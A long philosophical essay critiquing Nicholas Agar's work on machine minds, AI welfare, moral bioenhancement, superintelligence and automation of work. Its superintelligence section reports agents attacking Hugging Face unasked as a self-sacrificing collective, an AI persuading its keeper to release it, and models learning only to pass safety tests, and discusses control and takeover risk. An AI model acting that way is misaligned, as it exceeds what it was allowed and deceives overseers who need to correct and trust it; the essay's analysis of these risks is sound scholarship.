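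Caution therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. People who doubt that machines have minds should treat Alex as if it might have one, while people who believe that machines have minds should allow for the chance that Sam has none. Someone with a credence of .5 that Sam has a mind might reasonably refuse both to dismantle Sam and to marry it. These choices are consistent because the worst mistake in dismantling Sam would be to destroy a mind, and the worst mistake in marrying it would be to love something without one. If both refusals are reasonable, a machine should not get the benefit of the doubt in every decision.

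### How small a chance can be ignored?

Agar says in a footnote that some credences are too low to matter in practice. He suggests a credence of .001 for the claim that cutting down a tree makes it suffer, and says that people who fell trees can generally ignore the possibility. He does not say where between .001 and .3 a credence becomes high enough to act on.

Agar's own comparisons suggest that the threshold could be very low. A restaurateur who poisoned one plate in a thousand would still be a criminal. People insure their houses against fire, though the chance that a particular house will burn down in a given year is probably below .001. In the 2015 paper, Agar contrasts house fires with destruction by an alien death ray, which is so improbable that a homeowner should not spend time thinking about insuring against it. There are endless dangers of that kind, including sea monsters and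 escaped tyrannosaurs, and considering them all would take more effort than it was worth. This is a good reason to dismiss death rays, but a weaker one to dismiss the suffering of trees, because whether trees suffer is a single question and people cut down enormous numbers of them.

A fixed threshold is probably a mistake. If destroying a mind would be 10,000 times as bad as losing Alex's parts, sparing Alex is worthwhile at any credence above .0001 that Alex has a mind. If keeping Alex running used up money that would otherwise save lives, the credence would have to be much higher. Agar's earlier rule that moral insurance must be cheap allows for this, but in the 2019 paper, what we would give up by sparing Alex comes up only in a footnote, as the inconvenience of doing without some recyclable material.

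Some protections for present-day language models require about as little sacrifice. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. It took these steps while saying it was very uncertain whether the models had any moral status. A company can store a model's weights and reuse the computers, whereas Alex's creator has to destroy Alex to reuse the parts. Agar's argument supports such measures even at a credence well below .3. It gives much less support to stopping work on a useful model, which would mean giving up far more.

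### Building only clear cases

It might be better not to build machines like Alex. Joanna Bryson proposes that we limit the mental development of robots, so that we can be certain they have no minds and can use them as we like. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), propose an Excluded Middle Policy of creating only AIs whose moral status is clear, either because they obviously lack minds or because they obviously have them. They also want designers to make machines that provoke reactions suited to their real moral status, so that people don't mistreat a machine with feelings or grow devoted to one without them.

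Agar objects that we know much more about how to build a machine that certainly lacks a mind than about how to build one that certainly has one. Schwitzgebel and Garza had already recognized this difficulty, and they say that a society that keeps developing AI has a moral imperative to develop a good theory of consciousness. Agar replies that a theory philosophers would now accept as good would not be nearly good enough. He says we would need to be about as sure that the machine was conscious as we are that an ordinary human being is.

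This objection does not refute the Excluded Middle Policy, but it means that only one of the two options is available for now, so in practice the policy requires much the same as Bryson's proposal. Neither proposal helps once Alex exists, and Schwitzgebel and Garza would then ask more of Alex's creator than Agar does. They argue that if we made AIs with minds like ours, we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children.

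A 2026 essay, *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, offers a less absolute version of prevention, which aims to reduce the creation of machines with moral status, much as vaccines reduce disease without always eliminating it. Researchers would look for "markers" that make moral status more likely, such as continual learning, a body, or certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which a system feeds signals back into itself. When two designs were otherwise equally good, a company would choose the one with fewer markers. Governments could tax the markers, or require a license for any system whose probability of having moral status exceeded some level. To get a license, a developer might have to preserve the system's weights, interview it about its welfare and give it a way to leave. The requirements would become stricter as the probability of moral status rose.

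These tiers use Agar's credences and avoid his problem of a single threshold, since a developer's duties would grow with the probability. Someone would still have to set the levels and estimate the probabilities. The essay also acknowledges that developers might exploit loopholes in the definitions or make markers harder to detect, which would leave regulators with misleading evidence about the machines that most need protection.

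### Does human behavior show that a machine has a mind?

In the last part of his paper, Agar discusses what could justify changing these credences. Suppose engineers build a digital machine that behaves just as an intelligent human would. Agar argues that any reasonable judge should then become more confident that the future will contain thinking machines, even a follower of Searle who expects to keep denying that computers can think. He excludes only people whose credence is exactly 0 or 1, whom he considers overconfident.

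He has a good argument for this claim, but the claim is easy to mistake for a stronger one. There might never be a thinking machine, either because engineers fail to build anything capable enough or because no computer can think, whatever it does. Building a capable enough machine would remove only the first obstacle. Suppose someone has a credence of .3 that computers can think, and believes that, if they can, engineers have an even chance of building one that does. Her credence that there will be thinking machines is .15. When the machine appears, that credence could rise to .3 while her credence that computers can think stays at .3. The second credence is the one that matters for Alex, who has already been built.

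In Agar's example, a follower of Searle lowers their credence that no computer can think from .7 to .65, which raises their credence that computers can think from .3 to .35. The odds that computers can think therefore rise from 3:7 to 35:65. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in light of evidence, this change requires human behavior to be about 1.26 times as likely if computers can think as if they cannot.

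Agar comes closest to justifying such a shift when he compares the machine to a bloody knife in a murder inquiry. The knife makes it more likely that Ralph is the murderer, but also that he cut himself slicing bread. It makes it less likely that he is innocent and has nothing sharp. Similarly, a machine that behaves like a human is evidence against the possibility that computers can neither think nor act as if they do. Suppose our follower of Searle had given that possibility a probability of .14, with .3 for computers that can think and .56 for computers that can only act as if they do. If we ignore doubts about the engineers' skill, the new machine rules out the first possibility, and the probability that computers can think rises from .3 to .3/.86, or about .35.

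Other followers of Searle may have little or no reason to raise their estimate. Searle's imaginary room already answers questions as well as a Chinese speaker, so his followers may have expected mindless machines to do the same. Agar concedes that Searle might have confidently predicted the machine. Someone who thought the machine was 95 percent likely even if computers cannot think could raise their estimate from .3 to no more than about .31, and someone who was certain of the machine should stay at .3. Agar's argument therefore works only for people who doubted that a mindless machine could behave like us.

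This limitation is important for language models because they learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people fearing death, falling in love and describing their pain. We should expect a model trained this way to talk about feelings whether or not it has any. A plea for its life like HAL's would be weaker evidence from such a model than from a machine that had never come across such pleas. Solving a problem unlike any in its training might be some evidence that a model thinks, but much weaker evidence that it can suffer. Agar uses "mind" to cover both thinking and feeling, and Alex's moral claims may depend more on feeling.

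In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021), Henry Shevlin proposes that we give a machine moral consideration to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that already receive it. He cites the researcher Brian Tomasik's warning that people can build trivial systems that pass any simple test of a mental capacity. A good imitation is less likely to mislead us if we look at mechanisms, but we could overlook a mind that works quite differently from an animal's. The 2026 essay on prevention also relies largely on how systems work. It reports that existing AI systems have a modest number of markers, including sophisticated cognition, and that even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that these systems have moral status and worry mostly about future ones.

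Agar also expects public opinion to change in a less rational way. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to start going to church, in the hope that sincere belief would follow. Agar thinks a small, justified rise in credence could similarly lead people into the habit of talking to machines without wondering whether they have minds, until most people accept that they do. This prediction is plausible, but a habit of talking to machines is not evidence that they have minds. Agar himself had earlier dismissed Kurzweil's suggestion that we will accept machines' claims to consciousness partly because they will get angry if we don't. He pointed out that a phone that refused to work until you said it had a mind would give you no evidence that it had one. If most people come to believe in machine minds through habit, their agreement should not raise anyone's credence much further.

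### Living things without minds

Agar says that if Alex has no mind, destroying it is morally unproblematic, like breaking up an early prototype of a car. This is surprising, because in his first book, *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001), he argued that everything alive is valuable in its own right, with or without a mind, even a virus that infects bacteria.

Other defenders of this position, called biocentrism, usually begin with biological functions. They argue, for example, that a plant's vascular system evolved to carry water, so damaging it harms the plant. McShane (2019) explains in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* that Agar's argument is less direct. Agar holds that things have intrinsic value if they have states that represent something, and he uses evolutionary history to explain what those states represent. In his view, all living things have at least "biopreferences",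 which represent something in this sense but are not mental. A plant that grows towards the light could have something like a preference for light without feeling anything.

It isn't obvious why a mindless Alex should lack such preferences. Early biocentrists excluded cars and other machines because they thought a machine's purposes belong to the people who make and use it. McShane describes how John Basl challenged this by imagining an organism that scientists design from scratch. If it is identical to a wild plant, it would be strange to say that stepping on the wild plant harms it but stepping on the designed one doesn't. Basl concludes that selection by designers can give something interests, just as natural selection can, so machines have interests too. He does not think these interests matter morally, and in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) he argues that biocentrism is false.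 The comparison with organisms is closer for language models, because training strengthens whatever internal features help a model predict text. Some of those features are there because of what they do, much as a plant's vascular system is.

Agar has continued to distinguish living things from machines. In a 2022 UVA Law podcast, he told the legal scholar Michael Livermore that he might take back some later chapters of the book, where he tried to settle questions such as which species to save, but that he still thought "the merely alive do count". He contrasted living moss with a slab of concrete, and criticized the view that moss, like an iPhone, counts only because someone happens to like it. This distinction puts a mindless Alex in the same category as the iPhone. To justify it, Agar would have to explain why evolved preferences without feeling create value and designed ones do not, or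 show that designed machines have no comparable preferences.

Agar should, by his own method, have some credence that a mindless Alex matters a little. This would change few decisions. He accepts that living things die all the time and that we have to make trade-offs between them. So even if a mindless Alex had the same value as a patch of moss, its creator could usually dismantle it with a clear conscience.

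## Catastrophic risk, work and the promise of technology

Agar is cautious about enhancement and uploading, but he has argued against two drastic proposals for preventing catastrophe. One is Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's proposal to make people morally better by biomedical means, so that they can live safely with powerful technology. The other is Bostrom's proposal to delay advanced AI until we know how to control it.

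### Moral bioenhancement

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that human morality evolved for life in small groups whose simple tools could affect only their immediate surroundings. Since the middle of the last century, a few states have been able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will gain that power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. They doubt that moral education will be enough, so they also want scientists to look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice with drugs or genetic changes, which they call moral bioenhancement.

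Persson and Savulescu's main premise is that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most people with a car could kill several strangers today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox and had to work in every country, whereas someone who released the virus in the world's major airports could start an epidemic far more quickly. They compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses if you remove one card. The worst possible case is "Ultimate Harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

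Agar's commentary *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) responds to the book *Unfit for the Future*, where climate change is the most prominent danger. He grants that a treatment could in principle give everyone the moral outlook of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson. But he doubts that any pill would improve moral judgment directly. He thinks it would be more likely to strengthen one ingredient, such as empathy, reasoning or the commitment to act on one's conclusions, and that good judgment depends on the balance between them. For example, he describes a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She has plenty of empathy, but nearly all of it is for her child. He also suggests that someone with exceptional moral reasoning and commitment could become a terrorist.

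Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, objects that Agar leaves no room for levels between normal and excessive. Archbishop Desmond Tutu had extraordinary empathy for both the victims of apartheid and the white officers who had served it, and this improved his judgment. Women have more empathy than men on average and give more to charity. A drug that raised an average man's empathy to the average woman's level would hardly make him dangerous.

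Drake also questions Agar's trust in normal judgment. He imagines a parent who could spend $160,000 to send her child to MIT or $120,000 to send the child to Penn State. The $40,000 difference would pay to vaccinate about 2,815 African children, at $14.21 each, against diseases that kill and disable. Parents make choices like this all the time and hardly anyone blames them, though the result may be far worse than the theft of one dialysis machine.

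Drake's objections are strong enough to defeat Agar's claim that moral worsening is "almost inevitable", and Agar's other views make that claim even harder to defend. Tutu's empathy was within the human range, so a drug that produced it would count as a moderate enhancement, which Agar accepts. Agar also objects to how the drug works when he blames "the bypassing of reason" at the end of his commentary, but he judges other enhancements by how far they go.

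A narrower version of his worry survives, supported by Persson and Savulescu's own premise that harm is much easier than benefit. If they are right, one zealot with a biological weapon could do enough harm to outweigh the good that millions of slightly kinder people do. A drug that improved almost everyone but unbalanced one person in a million might therefore make Ultimate Harm more likely. The people most likely to use such weapons are also probably the least likely to take the drug. Climate change is a better case for moral bioenhancement, because cutting emissions depends on very large numbers of people voting and paying for it, and one unbalanced person can do little to prevent the cuts.

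### Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI roughly as capable as a human being could start to improve itself, with each improvement helping it to make the next. It might soon become a superintelligence, far exceeding the best human minds in many fields. It could kill us without hating us, because it wanted the resources we use or saw us as a threat to its goals. Giving it kinder goals is difficult, because a machine told to make people smile might do so by paralyzing their faces into smiles. Bostrom called the task of keeping such a machine safe the control problem, and urged that we delay human-level AI until we solve it.

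In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), Agar accepts that if a superintelligence set out to exterminate us, we could probably do little to stop it. But he thinks Bostrom's examples, such as an AI that talks its keeper into releasing it, support only this conditional claim. A case for delay also needs evidence that a superintelligence is likely to form that goal.

Agar then distinguishes unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those that we can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometers on one charge. Nobody yet knew how to build a car battery that would last for 600, but engineers knew roughly where to look and had been improving batteries steadily. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, so it would make no sense to start building cages for one. Agar puts the control problem in the same category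 as the battery. He expects progress in AI to provide the solution, so delaying that progress would also delay the solution.

He bases this on how unevenly AI had developed. Computers had mastered chess but still struggled with tasks that people find easy, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent, because it can represent much of the world but is poor at acting in it. He expected machines to become better agents gradually, which would give people many chances to correct them. If a clumsy cancer-research system decided to give people cancer, it would probably reveal its plan by recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers could then change its code and continue its moral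 education, much as parents correct a child. Agar also expected there to be many AIs of varying ability, which would restrain dangerous AIs as human communities restrain dangerous people.

Ten years later, Agar seems to have been right that there would be chances to correct early mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with part of Agar's case against delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

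But Amodei now wants to slow down. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that safety work needs time to catch up. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

The attack also casts doubt on Agar's hope that AIs would restrain one another. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Correcting models has also turned out to be harder than Agar expected. He thought programmers could rewrite "any offending lines of code", but the behavior of today's models comes mostly from their weights, so there may be no such line. Developers can retrain a model, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is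 hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on safety tests.

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models depends partly on what they cannot do. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes the models' lack of ability its first claim about misalignment, saying they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". This fits Agar's view that clumsy agents are relatively safe, but it does not support his view that the solution to the control problem arrives as agents become less clumsy. Outside checks on such claims are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on the company's internal version of the report.

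Agar's argument also depends on the change being gradual enough for people to keep up. In the same report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

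The comparison with batteries fails because a carmaker that offers a longer range has solved its customers' problem, whereas an AI company can sell a more capable model without knowing how to control the next one. There is therefore no guarantee that capability and control will improve together. Slowing progress on capability also need not slow progress on control. Under Amodei's plan, researchers would use the extra time to study the models they already have.

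Agar's confidence is also hard to reconcile with the standards he sets elsewhere. He requires advocates of radical enhancement to show that a good outcome is very probable, and he tells people considering uploading to take sincere, well-informed opponents seriously. Bostrom was such an opponent, yet Agar compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about an alien invasion. If he had given a credence of only 5 percent to the claim that AI progress would produce a superintelligence bent on our extinction, the risk of extinction would be close to 5 percent, since he accepts that we probably could not stop it.

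Agar calls the risk low without giving a number, and argues that the benefits of AI justify it. He compares it to a morning jog, which slightly raises your chance of dying that morning but can still be sensible because exercise is good for you. However, a jogger risks only her own life, while an AI developer may be risking everyone's. Agar's stronger argument is that delaying AI could also harm people, because AI might help to cure cancer and reduce poverty.

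### Does progress make people happier?

The year before, in *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), Agar had argued that people greatly overestimate how much technological progress will improve their well-being. People come to treat the technology they grow up with as normal, a process he calls hedonic normalization, so it adds less to their happiness than an outsider would expect. If you were sent back to the Middle Ages for good, you would probably be miserable without hot showers and antibiotics. Medieval people had never had these things and did not spend their lives missing them, so your misery would not show that they were miserable too.

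Agar thinks we make the same mistake when we imagine a future with cures for cancer and colonies on Mars. We think of how delighted we would be to arrive there, but the people who grow up in it will take these things for granted. He accepts that progress may make people happier, but by much less than they imagine, and he thinks societies should consider this when deciding how much priority to give progress.

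Hedonic normalization reduces the value of faster phones more than the value of better medicine. A medieval patient felt the surgeon's saw whether or not he had heard of anesthetics, and a child who survives leukemia gains decades of life even if she takes the drugs that saved her for granted. But hedonic normalization still weakens the argument Agar made in 2016. If progress adds less happiness than we expect, we would also lose less than we expect by waiting a few more years for most of what AI could provide.

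In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), Agar and his co-authors also warn of "horizon bias", the tendency to think that a technology will arrive soon because we can already imagine how it might work. Agar had introduced the idea in a 2020 Project Syndicate column, where he warned against letting past advances inflate our expectations of the next breakthrough. His own confidence that AI progress will solve the control problem may be an example of this bias.

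### Which jobs should people keep?

In *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019), Agar argues that people should share work with machines in a "social-digital economy". Machines would do the data-heavy work in the digital part, where efficiency matters most. The social part is built around contact between human minds, and people would do the jobs there in which feelings matter. A hospital might let a computer read its scans but keep human nurses to sit with frightened patients. Societies would have to choose this division and reject some kinds of automation, because Agar thinks machines will always be poor substitutes for people in work that involves direct human contact.

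*Always* is a strong word for Agar to use when he takes seriously the chance that machines could have minds. He gave only one reason for ending a relationship with Sam, the android from the dating site, which was that Sam *might* feel nothing. The claim also fits some jobs better than others. Many patients want a nurse who cares about them, but few people mind what a call-center worker feels. Human workers can fake warmth too, and employers often pay them to do so. Agar can reply that a bored waiter at least has feelings and might come to like you. That possibility matters more with a nurse or a teacher, whom people see often and depend on, than with someone they will never meet again.

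Agar gave another reason to doubt that machines can replace people in a 2020 interview with Project Syndicate. He stressed the importance of social interactions that we don't choose, and warned that technology cannot replace them. The user of an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, chooses when to interact with it. Someone who dealt only with such companions would miss out on people she would never have picked as friends, such as a neighbor. But this argument doesn't count against having an AI companion as well as human friends.

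Agar's division of work would also cost money. If machines take over the data-heavy jobs, the people who would have done them can move into the social economy only if someone pays for more nurses, teachers and carers.

Machines could also take over this work without being good at it. A care home that is short of money might buy a chatbot that is poor company for its residents but costs almost nothing. This supports Agar's view that societies must choose which jobs to protect, since employers may not protect these jobs even if he is right about the value of human contact.

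### Columns on generative AI

Agar has revised some of these ideas in newspaper and magazine columns since chatbots became common. In February 2023, he suggested that imagination rather than reason may be humanity's real "superpower", because generative AI fakes rationality so easily. This is a riskier way to distinguish people from machines than the one in his 2019 book. A machine that can imitate reasoning may also be able to imitate imagination, and someone who wants a good story may not care whether a person wrote it. The book's distinction is safer because a patient who wants a nurse to care about her has a reason to mind whether the caring is real.

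His columns on the professions are less protective of human workers than the book might suggest. Agar argues that patients should resist AI in health care by using the threat of it to get a better deal from medical businesses, not by defending an unjust status quo. Specialists will have to improve if they want to be "worth saving from automation". The case for the social economy therefore depends on workers providing the human contact that was supposed to justify keeping them, and a doctor who has no time to listen to patients offers little of it.

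He is similarly critical of universities. He accuses professors of hypocrisy for punishing students who use AI while publishing with academic presses whose output helps to train it. He thinks they should either go easier on their students or stop publishing with those presses, and he hopes the disruption will push universities towards a more inclusive humanities. He would also automate some powerful people's jobs. If companies replace their chief executives with machines, he says, they should model the machines on the chief executives of the 1970s, before the pay gap between executives and everyone else grew so wide.

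In 2016, Agar thought we should worry less about AI itself than about malevolent people who gain control of it. He argued that a powerful AI with a good moral education would probably refuse an owner's order to kill people. But whoever controls the AI's training also controls its moral education, so a company or a government could train the same machine to obey. Two of Agar's latest columns are about the people who control AI in war. In one, he asks which group AI should make redundant first, the charismatic leaders who call for wars or the people who have to die in them. In the other, he discusses what Australians should learn from the stand-off between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and asks who is "following the money".
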